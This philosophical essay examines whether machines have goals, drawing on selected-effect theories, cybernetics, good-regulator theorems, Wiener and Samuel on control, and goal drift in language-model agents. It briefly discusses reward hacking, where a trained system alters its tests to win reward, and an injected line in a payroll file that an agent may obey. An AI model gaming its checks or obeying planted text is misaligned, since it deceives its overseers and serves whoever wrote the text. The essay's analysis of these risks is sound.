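A thermostat set by hand turns on the heater because that warms the room, but only in the sense that an engineer foresaw the effect and wired the thermostat to produce it. Warming the room in the past did not change the thermostat, whereas opening the chest in the game changed the player. So the player arguably has a purpose, while the thermostat only serves someone else's.

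Butlin does not extend this to every trained system. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned from labelled pictures. It has the function of classifying images, but he denies that it has a goal. Its answer to one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could not learn to do one thing for the sake of another. For Butlin, an agent must have learned to act through a process that responds to how its outputs affect its later inputs, and so its later success. Such a system remains an agent after training ends. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that systems may even act for reasons if they search ahead using a model of their environment.

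Engineers could build a version of Swampman by recording every move of the game player and training a second network to copy those moves. Both networks would take the key in the same situations. Butlin holds that only the original is an agent, because for the copy, the value of the key explains only where the training data came from.

This is hard to reconcile with Wright's formula. The copy takes the key because the original did, and the original did because taking the key led to the chest. Animals also inherit behaviour that succeeded in others, and nobody thinks the behaviour lacks a purpose because it was inherited. Butlin can insist that a system has goals only if it has itself learned in the right way, but Wright's formula doesn't require this.

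The point matters for language models, which first learn to predict text written by people who had goals. In 2022 Butlin argued that models trained only in this way are not agents, because their outputs during training do not affect their later inputs. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, where outputs do affect later inputs, so Butlin's argument does not apply to those models.

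Heylighen accepts that training is selection but denies that it gives AI systems values of their own. He argues that they have "acquired preferences" because they don't have to keep themselves going and because people selected them for usefulness. *Subjective functions* (2025) similarly notes that in standard reinforcement learning the goal comes from outside the agent and is defined independently of the agent's features. The paper proposes systems that generate goals from their own expected prediction errors.

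But an external standard cannot disqualify a trained system, since no fish chose reproduction as the standard by which its ancestors were selected. Heylighen's better argument is that AI systems do not maintain themselves, which concerns what they are now, not how they were selected. He also infers that systems selected for usefulness will have no drive to acquire resources. The game is a small counterexample, since a system trained only to score points learned to collect keys.

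Natural selection works on a population of variants that arose without regard to their usefulness, whereas engineers often train a single network by calculating which small changes to its connections would reduce its error. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* still describes such training as a strong and highly directed kind of selection. The difference matters little for Wright's formula, because behaviour can occur on account of its effects whether the changes were blind or calculated. It matters more to anyone who thinks purposes require competition between variants.

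### What training selected for and what the system pursues

Suppose that programmers reward a system whenever its code passes a set of tests, and it learns to alter the tests. This is *reward hacking*, which Heylighen describes as exploiting a loophole to gain reward without achieving what the designer intended. On a selection account, the programmers rewarded the wrong thing, but the system is not malfunctioning, because altering the tests is what the reward favoured.

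It is harder to say what a system is pursuing when its circumstances change after training. Suppose the chest in the game was always in the north-east corner during training, and the engineers move it afterwards. The system takes the key, walks to the corner and stays there. Was it trying to open the chest, or only to reach the corner?

A selected-effect theorist can answer that the system was trying to open the chest. Walking to the corner persisted only because opening the chest there was rewarded, so on this account the system has made a mistake. But assuming that it is heading for the corner will better predict where it goes next.

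Heylighen describes a similar gap in animals. A taste for sweetness guides them towards nourishing fruit, but it can also lead them to eat sweet fruit that is poisonous. Natural selection eliminates animals that make such mistakes systematically, but a system that has finished training gets no further correction of this kind.

A person's desire need not be for the effect that led selection to favour it. Evolution may explain why someone likes sweet things, but when she chooses a sweet drink without calories, she wants the sweetness and has not failed to get what she was after. A defender of the selection view could reply that she has a second history, because sweet drinks have rewarded her during her own life. But the game player has only one history, in which the corner and the chest always occurred together.

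The system may pursue reward itself rather than the corner or the chest, but the fact that reward selected its behaviour does not show this. The system keeps taking the key after the engineers stop rewarding it, and past rewards explain why, whether or not it now wants reward. The idea that it pursues reward fits the *reward hypothesis*, that all goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this hypothesis as one of the dogmas that have shaped the field.

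If the system is heading for the corner and not the chest, something about its present state must make that true. Selection explains how the state arose, but may not determine what the state is directed at. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues for a different limit, that selection-based theories can explain what a state represents within a system already organised to use such states, but not how that organisation first appeared.

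## Must a goal be represented inside the machine?

The game player that walks to the empty corner must differ in some way from one that would look for the chest. It might store a description of the corner and steer by it, or it might only have habits, such as going right and then up after taking a key, with no part that represents a destination. Philosophers disagree about whether such habits would amount to a goal. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) required nothing inside the player, because it defined a goal as a relation between a thing and its surroundings. Taylor required a desire and Mayr a program, and the best cybernetic answer to the problem of missing goals also puts a target inside the system.

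### Can an observer find feedback without opening the machine?

If we are to recognise purposes from behaviour alone, as Rosenblueth and Wiener wanted, we must be able to recognise feedback that way too. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that nobody had examined the concept closely. Taylor and Scheffler had attacked the behaviourism of the 1943 paper and its use of the word "teleological", but they accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition, as the cyberneticians did.

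Intuition is a poor guide here. Suppose two sealed boxes each double any voltage you apply. One contains an amplifier that multiplies by 2. The other contains an amplifier that multiplies by 10, and a wire that carries four tenths of the output back and subtracts it from the input. If the input is *x* and the output is *y*, then in the second box:

*y* = 10 × (*x* − 0.4*y*), which gives *y* = 2*x*

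Apart from small differences in speed, the two boxes respond identically to any series of input voltages, although only the second contains feedback. If both amplifiers lose a fifth of their strength, the first box multiplies its input by 1.6 and the second by about 1.9. But you would have to open the boxes to weaken the amplifiers, and the 1943 paper assigned that kind of study to the functional method.

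A torpedo is an easier case, because its feedback loop runs through the sea. When it steers, it changes the direction from which the ship's sound reaches it. An observer can break the loop by silencing the ship, or test it by moving the ship, without touching the torpedo. So observers can sometimes detect feedback from outside the machine, but they have to change its surroundings as well as watch it.

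Scholars still disagree about whether the 1943 account concerned behaviour or mechanism. Lee and McShea class it as mechanistic and contrast it with the behavioural accounts of Sommerhoff and Braithwaite. Nahas reads it as behavioural. Each reading fits part of the paper, which recommends a behavioural method but defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by error.

### Powers and the reference signal

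William Powers, whose view of control implied that the torpedo was only pursuing a sound, thought the cyberneticians had found the right mechanism but psychologists had misread it. In his 1978 paper, he traced the misreading partly to a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*, in which the difference between an arrow marked "input" and the feedback drives the output. Psychologists took this input to be a stimulus, such as a light or a sound. Powers argued that it is the reference signal, like the speed set on a cruise control. Powers (1960) had already identified Wiener's "input" with the reference level.

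Engineers draw the reference signal as an input because a person sets it, for example by turning the dial of a thermostat. Powers held that in an organism, by contrast, internal processes set the reference signals, and he wrote that "another name for a natural reference signal is purpose". In *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, the neuroscientist Yin (2013) treats this internal source as the chief difference between organisms and the control systems people have built. An experimenter can influence an animal's reference signals only indirectly, for example by depriving it of food.

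Powers also held that control systems control what they sense rather than what they do. A thermostat keeps the room at nearly the same temperature all winter, while the fuel it burns varies widely from day to day. An electric fan, by contrast, turns at the same speed however hot the room gets. Walking is more like the thermostat. As Yin explains, if your nerves repeated exactly the signals that took you home yesterday, you would not get home today, because the wind and the ground would push you differently.

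The same idea predicts how hard an animal will work for food. Suppose an animal presses a lever to keep its intake at two pellets a minute. If each pellet takes 10 presses, it will press 20 times a minute, and if each takes 20, it will press 40 times. If the experimenter adds one free pellet a minute, the animal will do half the work, and if he adds two, it will stop. Powers thought that known results fitted this pattern, except perhaps when the number of presses required was extreme. A psychologist who recorded only the lever presses would see them change with the schedule, and might miss that the animal's intake stays the same.

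### Testing for a controlled variable

Powers recommended finding out what a system controls by disturbing a variable and seeing whether the system resists. The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls and works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did not respond. He then applies the disturbance. If the variable changes much less than expected, he stops the system from sensing it and checks that control breaks down.

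In each of Powers's six experiments, a person watched a screen and held a handle that moved a bar of light up and down. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance, so the bar's position was the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. The person could detect the disturbance only by watching the bar. A typical run lasted a minute.

When Powers asked practised people to hold the bar level with a row of dots, their typical error was about 2% of the full range. Their hand movements mirrored the disturbance, usually with a correlation stronger than 0.99. The correlation between the bar and the handle was usually below 0.1. An experimenter looking for the cause of the hand movements would therefore have ruled out the bar, the only thing in the loop that people could see.

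People did equally well when they chose a different position for the bar. They could also move it in a slow rhythm, and they kept that rhythm regular once the disturbance began by moving the handle irregularly. In another experiment, Powers changed how the handle affected the bar. Most people did not notice and kept the bar steady, but the curve relating their hand movements to the disturbance changed to suit the new connection. An experimenter could have mistaken that curve, which described the apparatus, for a law of human behaviour.

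In the experiment most useful for the question of inner goals, Powers asked people to pick any one of four bars and hold it steady with a handle. The handle moved all four bars at once, two up and two down, and each bar had its own disturbance.

Powers identified the bar a person had picked by comparing each bar's actual variance with the variance expected if the handle's movements and the disturbance were unrelated. For example, if each alone would give a bar a variance of 100, the expected variance is 200. If the actual variance is 4, the handle must have been cancelling the disturbance. His stability score is zero when a bar varies as much as expected and negative when it varies less. The chosen bar typically scored between −4 and −9, while the others scored between +1 and −1 in short runs and close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Covering the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard ended the control,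 but covering the others made no difference.

People could also control relations between the bars, for instance by keeping two level with each other while both wandered up and down. Powers counted 16 such arrangements of the display that a person could hold steady, though only one at a time.

Powers reported typical results for practised people rather than group statistics, but the effects are so large that this hardly matters. The screen, the handle and the disturbances were the same whichever bar a person chose, so something about the person must have determined which bar stayed still. This is good evidence that what a person pursues depends on an inner state.

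It is weaker evidence that the state is a reference signal of the kind in Wiener's diagram. Powers's equations allow any relation between the person's input and output, and he measured the reference value from outside, as the bar's position when there was no disturbance. Watt's governor has a reference value in this sense. But its metal balls both sense the speed and set the target, so heavier balls would change how the governor responds to every speed. With cruise control, the driver can change the setting without changing the speed sensor. Having a setting separate from the sensor seems a reasonable minimum for saying that a machine represents its target.

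Resistance to disturbance is also too broad a criterion, since the marble in the bowl meets it. Powers can exclude the marble with the last step of his test, because the marble has no senses for an experimenter to block.

Even when a machine has a separate setting, what the setting represents is not obvious. Yin calls a thermostat's set temperature "a representation of a future state". Suppose you set the thermostat to 25°C, but its sensor reads two degrees too high. The room will settle at 23°C, and the thermostat will have no error left to correct. The setting seems to represent a sensor reading, which the person who turned the dial takes to be the room's temperature.

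### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby tried to prove that a successful regulator must be a model of whatever it regulates. They thought this result would change "the status of model-making from optional to compulsory" for engineers, and that neurophysiologists would learn from it what a brain has to do.

Their proof concerns a system that can be in various states, a regulator that can take various actions, and an outcome that depends on both. A controller that heats or cools a room is a simple example of a regulator.

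| Weather | If it heats | If it does nothing | If it cools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | chilly | freezing |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | chilly |
| Hot | sweltering | hot | comfortable |

Conant and Ashby measure success by *entropy*, which is larger when probability is spread more evenly over different outcomes and zero when the outcome is always the same. Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. On cold days the controller tosses a coin to decide whether to heat or do nothing, and on other days it does what keeps the room comfortable. The room is comfortable five times out of six and chilly once, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the controller always heats on cold days, the entropy falls to zero.

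The general proof works in the same way. Suppose that in one state of the system a regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. It is not the best possible regulator, because it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is already more common overall. If both actions lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random does not raise the entropy, but Conant and Ashby count it as unnecessary complexity. The theorem therefore establishes only that the simplest of the best regulators takes one definite action in each state of the system.

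The proof assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay the same or change only slowly, that the state and the action together determine the outcome, and that the regulator knows the state exactly. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later dropped the second requirement. John Wentworth, in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), points out that Conant and Ashby did not make the third clear. They first describe a regulator that receives information about disturbances, then give a proof for one that responds directly to the state of the system.

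### Why "model" means so little here

Conant and Ashby call a regulator a model if the system's state determines the regulator's action. In the table this sounds natural, because you could work out the weather from what the best controller is doing. But in a deep cellar that is comfortable in all weather unless someone heats or cools it, the best controller never does anything. It still counts as a model of the weather, since its action is fixed for each kind of weather, but you could learn nothing about the weather by watching it. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* concludes from cases like this that the result is neat mathematics about entropy but tells us little about models.

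The theorem has even less to do with goals. Conant and Ashby began with a set of good outcomes for the regulator to bring about, then replaced that criterion with low entropy in the outcomes. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* repeats Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably heats a room to 350°F. This would kill everyone in the room, but the thermostat still counts as a good regulator because the outcome is almost certain and its entropy is therefore low. Nothing in the proof requires the regulator to contain its goal, or even to have a recognisable one.

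Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, welcome this separation and argue that a regulator can come to match a system through statistical regularities, without any purpose. They illustrate this with physical models, such as avalanches in a sandpile, so their case is more suggestion than proof.

Wentworth describes conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator has to make the best possible decisions. It receives information at two times and has to keep some of the earlier information until it acts. Storage uses resources, so it keeps as little as it can. Depending on the later information, it can face many different problems, so that any difference in its information about the system could affect the best action in at least one of them.

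Imagine a ship's navigator who takes readings at noon and receives orders at midnight, which may name any port to reach or rock to avoid. He doesn't need to remember the readings, but he must keep everything they imply about where the ship is, because he cannot tell which part he will need. Wentworth proves that, under his conditions, the stored information is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the earlier evidence. That information deserves to be called a model, but the navigator builds it before somebody else gives him a destination.

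### Beliefs that an observer supplies

Wentworth's conditions leave out many simple machines that regulate well. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, cover all of them by changing what it means to have a model. They consider an agent with internal states. At each step, the agent acts on its surroundings and receives sensor readings, without randomness. An observer chooses a "good set" of situations. The agent is a good regulator if there are starting points from which it and its surroundings stay in the good set forever.

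Suppose a heater warms a room by one degree a minute when it is on, and the room cools by one degree a minute when the heater is off. After each minute, the thermostat switches the heater on if it senses 19°C or less, and off if it senses 20°C or more. If the heater starts on at 18°C or 19°C, or off at 20°C or 21°C, the room's temperature will stay in the range from 18°C to 21°C.

An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 18°C or 19°C, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20°C or 21°C. Each new reading changes this supposed belief as it would change the belief of a careful reasoner with a poor memory for detail. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator in their sense can be interpreted this way, and that any agent that can be interpreted as having such beliefs about its actual surroundings is a good regulator.

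Virgo and colleagues are clear that the beliefs remain an interpretation even with the proof. They regard the pattern that makes the interpretation possible as a real feature of the system, but the observer chooses the interpretation. Some interpretations are hardly worth making. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can credit it with the unchanging belief that the door is where it should be. The interpretation is much more informative for a detective who rules out suspects one by one, because the detective's beliefs change with the evidence.

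The observer also chooses the goal. The thermostat keeps the room between 18°C and 21°C, so it also keeps it between 10°C and 30°C, and above freezing. It is a good regulator for each of these good sets, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer one. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the designer's intentions might settle the choice for a robot, and evolutionary history for an organism. They also mention the enactivist proposal to privilege the states in which the system continues to exist, but all three criteria come from outside the theorem.

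### What a capable agent's choices reveal

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can arise without inner representations. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reject this for agents that can achieve a wide enough range of goals. They define a *world model* as an approximation of the probability that each action leads from one state of the world to another.

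They assume a world with finitely many states, where the agent sees everything and can get from any state to any other, and where the probabilities never change. The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal is a sequence of steps to complete, or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to carry out a series of repairs or else find an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent's chance of success may fall short of the best possible chance by at most a fraction δ. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

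Richens and colleagues extract the world model by offering the agent choices. Suppose a lever opens a gate with a probability that you don't know and a very good agent does. You give the agent the goal of pulling the lever 50 times and having the gate open either at most 20 times or more than 20 times. Its first action must show which of the two it is attempting. You then repeat the offer with 21 in place of 20, then 22, and so on. If the agent first switches to "at most" when the number reaches 30, the probability is about 30 in 50, or 0.6.

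Their theorem limits the error of such estimates. If the true probability is *P*, then:

error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

With *P* = 0.6 and δ = 0.1, an agent that can manage goals of depth 51 reveals the probability to within about 0.10. At depth 5,001, the error is at most about 0.01. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is good only at goals it must reach with its next step can make perfect choices without revealing any of the probabilities.

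They also tried the method on agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The paper also shows that the agent needs to be good at far fewer goals than the original theorem required.

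This is a much stronger result than Conant and Ashby's, because the recovered model can predict what will happen. But the agent still "contains" the model only in a weak sense. In principle, a huge table listing the right action for every history and every goal would satisfy the definition of an agent, and you could calculate the probabilities from the table even though they appear nowhere in it. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. Other researchers use "world model" even more loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term now covers video generators and learned simulators, and one can view even a plain policy for choosing actions as implicitly containing a model of the world.

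The theorem takes the agent's goal as a premise, so it does not show that a capable agent must have a goal of its own, or that it stores one between tasks. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. A planner works out a policy from a world model and a goal. *Inverse reinforcement learning* works out a goal from a policy and a world model. Their own method works out a world model from a policy and a goal, and the experimenter gives the agent that goal as an input.

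### What evidence would settle it

A machine whose goal never changes does not need to represent it separately, as Watt's governor shows. A machine that can pursue different goals in the same circumstances must be in a different internal state for each one. If it heads for the corner on Monday and the door on Tuesday, and nothing outside it has changed, something inside it must have. Powers's four bars illustrate the same point. But the internal difference could be just the position of a switch that selects one of two practised routes, and that switch describes neither the corner nor the door.

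To find out whether there is more than a switch, engineers would have to change the machine's internal state and watch what it does. Suppose they find a few values inside the game player that seem connected with the north-east corner. When they alter these values, the player heads for the south-west corner from wherever it starts, finding its way round walls it has never met. Practised routes could not explain this, so the obvious conclusion is that the player uses the values to represent a place. If altering them only makes the player stumble, or swaps one familiar route for another, habits are the better explanation. Training a classifier to read the destination from the player's internal states would not be enough, because those states can carry information that doesn't affect where the player goes.

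Even if changing the values redirects the player, they might represent where it expects to find the chest rather than a place it is trying to reach. Changing an expectation would redirect the player just as well as changing a goal. The engineers could test which it is by putting the chest in plain view somewhere else. A player whose goal was the chest should turn towards it, while one whose goal was the corner should keep walking.

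## Whose goal does a machine pursue?

Even if the player turns towards the chest, its engineers designed the game and chose the reward, so one could say that opening the chest is their goal, not the player's. One could say the same of a torpedo or a thermostat, whose makers fixed both the target and the way of reaching it. This objection is harder to make about a machine that finds its own way of behaving, such as the one Ashby built in the 1940s.

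### The homeostat

The homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet that could swing to either side of a central position. Each unit sent the other three an electric current roughly proportional to how far its magnet had swung (Ashby, *Design for a Brain*, 1952). The incoming currents ran through coils that pushed the unit's own magnet. So when one magnet moved, it pushed the others, and their movements changed the currents that pushed it.

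Each connection had a strength and a direction, since the same current could push a magnet left or right. With some settings, all four magnets returned to the centre and resisted displacement, but with others they swung away faster and faster.

So far this is an ordinary feedback system that may or may not be stable. Ashby added a second, slower loop. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a switch in that unit began to step through its 25 positions. Each position gave the unit's connections new values, which Ashby had taken from a published table of random numbers. The switch stopped when the magnet came back inside the limit. Four such switches allow 25⁴ = 390,625 combinations.

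Ashby called a system *ultrastable* if it keeps changing its own connections until it reaches an arrangement that holds its variables within their limits. In the simplest demonstration, one unit acted on itself. The operator reversed its connection by hand, so that the current pushed the magnet away from the centre. The magnet passed the limit, the switch moved once, and its new position happened to bring the magnet back. When the operator reversed the connection again, the first three positions failed and the fourth worked. If half the positions push the magnet the right way, chance alone will produce three failures in a row about one time in eight.

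Ashby compared the homeostat with an aircraft's automatic pilot. Suppose a mechanic reverses the pilot's connections to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the aircraft. An ordinary automatic pilot will respond to a small roll by increasing it, and will keep increasing it. A homeostat would also increase the roll, but only until the roll passed its limit. It would then try other connections until one levelled the aircraft, provided it found one in time.

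In the most convincing test, Ashby joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so that they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches moved until it was stable again. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable once more, so the new switch settings worked only with the fibre in place. Ashby had not thought of this complication when he built the machine, so he could not have designed the solution in advance.

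According to Time's *The Thinking Machine*, Ashby said that practical calculating machines, unlike the homeostat, merely take orders and carry them out in complicated but predetermined ways. The contrast is fair about the means, because the homeostat's switches could change its connections. But the homeostat also had a built-in order to keep its magnets within about 45 degrees of the centre, and the switches could not change that limit. If every combination of connections had let a magnet swing to 50 degrees, the machine would have kept switching for as long as it had power, because it could not raise the limit to 60.

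Ashby thought that animals adapt as the homeostat does, by changing what they do until the disturbance stops. One of his examples was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that the zoologist Herbert Jennings had described. When coloured grains drift onto a *Stentor*, it first bends to one side. If the grains keep coming, it briefly reverses the current of water that brings them, then contracts into its tube, and finally breaks loose and swims away.

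In an animal, however, the limits protect its life. Ashby noted that an animal's behaviour must change before a variable such as temperature or blood chemistry reaches a value that would kill it. A homeostat comes to no harm if its magnets stay past 45 degrees. Ashby put quotation marks around "aim" when he applied the word to the machine. The homeostat showed that a machine can reach a goal by means its builder never thought of, but it could not choose or change that goal.

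It was also slow to find a way to reach its goal. Suppose each unit has an even chance of landing on a suitable setting in each trial, and all must do so at once. The average number of trials is then 2 to the power of the number of units, which is 16 for four units but more than a million for 20. A machine that learned from failed settings, instead of just discarding them, could need far fewer trials.

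### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

By the end of the 1950s, Arthur Samuel of IBM had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) used such programs to dispute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People took this belief to mean that they would always remain in control. Wiener replied that a programmer has already lost complete control of a checkers program that beats him, because he can no longer foresee its strategy.

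Wiener's main warning concerned purposes that people state badly. We had better be sure, he wrote, that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". A factory programmed to maximise bottle production may bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it months ago. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer pays him exactly that as consolation for his son's death in the machinery. A machine that learned to fight a nuclear war would have to practise on war games, since there would be too few real wars to learn from. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might choose a strategy that won under those rules but destroyed the country.

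Wiener pointed out that switching a machine off in time is a feedback action, which requires information as well as the power to act. He compared the owner with a kind of patient he had described in *Cybernetics*, who falls because he cannot feel where his legs are. If a machine works much faster than we can follow, we may not know when to switch it off, even with the switch within reach.

None of this requires a machine with wishes of its own, since the factory does exactly what the programmer told it to do. But Wiener also compared learning machines with slaves. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, and Wiener thought that nobody can be completely both. He supposed that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master. This danger differs from the factory's because the slave already had wishes of his own before he was bought.

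Samuel answered in *Science* that September. His central claim, as quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, was that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified. He thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

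This is a reasonable answer to the comparison with slaves, but it does not address the bottle factory, where the programmer specified the intention in advance and the owner went bankrupt as a result. Subsidiary intentions may be worse. If the factory's rules require it to remove whatever slows production, it may cut the time allowed for safety checks. Doing so follows from the programmer's intention, although he would have forbidden it.

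Samuel's choice between magic and illusion also leaves out the 1943 view that people's purposes are real and that some machines have purposes in the same sense.

### What the checkers program could change

*Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) provides better evidence than either man's general remarks. It describes a checkers program that looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it might reach. The program scored each position by measuring features of the board, such as how freely each side could move, multiplying each measurement by a weight, and adding the results.

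To improve the weights, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. After each of its moves, Alpha compared its earlier score for the position with a new score calculated by looking ahead, and used any difference to adjust its weights. Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights, and if Alpha lost too often, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights. Samuel reported that 8 or 10 hours of such play were enough for a program to play better than the person who wrote it.

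| Part of the program | What settled it |
|---|---|
| The rules of checkers | Samuel |
| That having more pieces than the opponent is good | Samuel |
| The list of 38 other features | Samuel |
| Which 16 of the 38 to use | Learning |
| Whether each of the 16 is good or bad, and its weight | Learning |
| Each move | Looking ahead with the current weights |

Learning could change almost everything about how Arthur Samuel's checkers program played, but it did not change the sign of the term for pieces. Samuel called this sign, in effect, "one of the instructions to the machine defining its task". If he had reversed it, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces, and practice would only have made it better at losing them.

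Samuel was right that the program's final goal came from him, but the program wouldn't necessarily do what he wanted during a game. It followed its stored scores and weights. If he had wanted to let a child win, the program would still have played to win unless he changed it.

Samuel's paper contains a small example of the problem Wiener described. Two kings against one is almost always a winning position. Once an early version of the program had stored enough of these positions as wins, every move would lead to another "win", and the scores would not favor the move that finished the game. Samuel wanted the program to win, but it was scoring moves only by whether they led to positions from which it could win. He fixed this by reducing a score slightly for each move needed to reach the result. If a win counts 100 and each move subtracts 1, a win in three moves scores 97 and a win in nine scores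 91, so the program takes the shorter route.

He found that mistake because the program harmlessly wasted time while he watched. Wiener worried about machines whose mistakes would happen faster and do more damage.

Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In draft comments on an earlier paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later fear of automation as an almost paranoid obsession. He preferred Wiener's 1952 view that the dangers of machines were not those of an independent will but "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Yet Wiener's 1960 warning is close to that view, apart from the comparison with slaves, since the bottle factory is a material embodiment of its owner's shortcomings.

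### Goals given in words

Samuel could change his program's goal only by changing the program. In 1969 the English cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished two kinds of system by whether people can communicate with them about their goals. He called a system *taciturn* if an observer has to discover or assert what its goal is. He called a system *language-oriented* if people can use a shared language to ask or tell it to adopt a goal, and if it can describe its own goals in that language.

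The homeostat, the torpedo and the checkers program are taciturn. A person is language-oriented, since you can ask a friend to watch your soup and later ask what she is doing at the stove. A thermostat with a dial and a display is a borderline case. You can set its target and read the target back, but all you can tell it or learn from it is a number of degrees.

When you give someone a goal in words, they have to work out what you meant. If you ask a friend to watch the soup, she will probably turn the heat down when it starts to burn, but she may take you literally and only watch. She adopts the goal as she understands it, which can differ from the one you had in mind even if she is entirely willing to help.

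Wiener blamed bad results on incomplete communication about purpose between two agencies foreign to each other. The bottle factory had no way to ask whether it should stop if nobody bought the bottles, but what Pask called a language-oriented system could ask. Its answers about its own goals might still be inaccurate, since people sometimes misdescribe theirs.

### Agent cybernetics and goal drift

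Today's AI agents are language-oriented by Pask's test. Suppose a company tells an agent to make its payroll program run twice as fast without changing anybody's pay. A language model reads the instruction and chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a test. Software around the model, called a *harness*, carries out the action and adds the result to the *context*, the running text that the model reads to choose its next action. The agent may repeat this cycle thousands of times.

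Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* that engineers have built AI agents by trial and error, and that cybernetics could supply the missing science. They call the result *agent cybernetics*. One of its six principles concerns *goal drift*, in which an agent's working objective moves away from its assigned task. They attribute this to intermediate results, error messages and smaller tasks piling up in the context until the original instruction has little influence.

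After several hundred edits, for example, the payroll agent may be working only to make the current file run and pass the next test. It drops a rule about night-shift pay that no test covers, so the finished program is fast but gets that pay wrong. Wang and colleagues give a similar example from research, where an agent sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and gradually turns to comparing ways of wording prompts, through steps that each look sensible given the one before.

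If a model's instruction has 200 words and each of 1,000 steps adds 100 more, the instruction ends up as about 0.2% of the context. A model doesn't give every word equal weight, so this percentage doesn't measure how much influence the instruction has lost.

Agents might also drift because their instructions and feedback are both text in the same context, so feedback can interfere with the goal. In a car with cruise control, the speed sensor cannot change the speed the driver set. But if an agent reads a payroll file containing the sentence "Always increase the manager's bonus", the model may treat it as an instruction, although the company never gave it. The agent would then be pursuing the goal of whoever wrote the sentence.

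Wang and colleagues recommend two loops to control drift. In the fast loop, the harness puts the original instruction back into the context every 20 to 50 steps, with a list of what the agent has finished, what remains and what is broken. For a research agent, the harness also compares each new search with the original question and flags any that differs too much. This second check seems less reliable. A search about an obscure theorem may be what the agent needs even if it shares few words with the question, and an agent that has drifted can keep using the original terms.

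The slow loop begins when reminders have failed. If the same parts of the task are still broken after several checks, the agent should reformulate the goal, divide it differently or ask a person. These are proposals, and Wang and colleagues report no measurements of how often agents drift or how much the loops would help. They also say existing agents mostly lack the slow loop.

Wang and colleagues trace the design to Ashby and describe his slow loop as one that changes the limits within which a system tries to stay, but the homeostat's slow loop changed the connections and left the limits at 45 degrees. An agent built like the homeostat would keep looking for new ways to double the payroll program's speed, whereas the agent they want could conclude that the task should be to make the program one and a half times as fast.

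Someone then has to judge whether the new goal is an improvement. Wang and colleagues want the agent to distinguish a change that the evidence supports from one that merely fits what it has been doing lately. But the agent needs a standard for this, and the standard can also drift if it is part of the same context. Wang and colleagues require explicit confirmation before a research agent replaces its question with a new one. If a person gives the confirmation, the final standard lies outside the machine. But they also want agents to improve themselves without human intervention, and don't fully explain how this fits with requiring confirmation.

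### Revising a goal and having one's own

An agent with a working slow loop would revise its goals, which Samuel's program could not do. This ability arguably doesn't give the agent goals of its own, because the norms it uses to revise them still come from outside. The payroll agent, for example, may settle for a smaller increase in speed because the company wants a program that is both fast and correct.

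López-Díaz and Gershenson support this reply by contrasting borrowed purposes with intrinsic ones. An artefact's norms come from its user or designer, while an organism's norms concern its own existence, because its parts maintain one another. They call the further ability to rebuild those norms, along with the means of sensing and acting, *open-endedness*. An agent that rewrites a sentence in its own context does much less.

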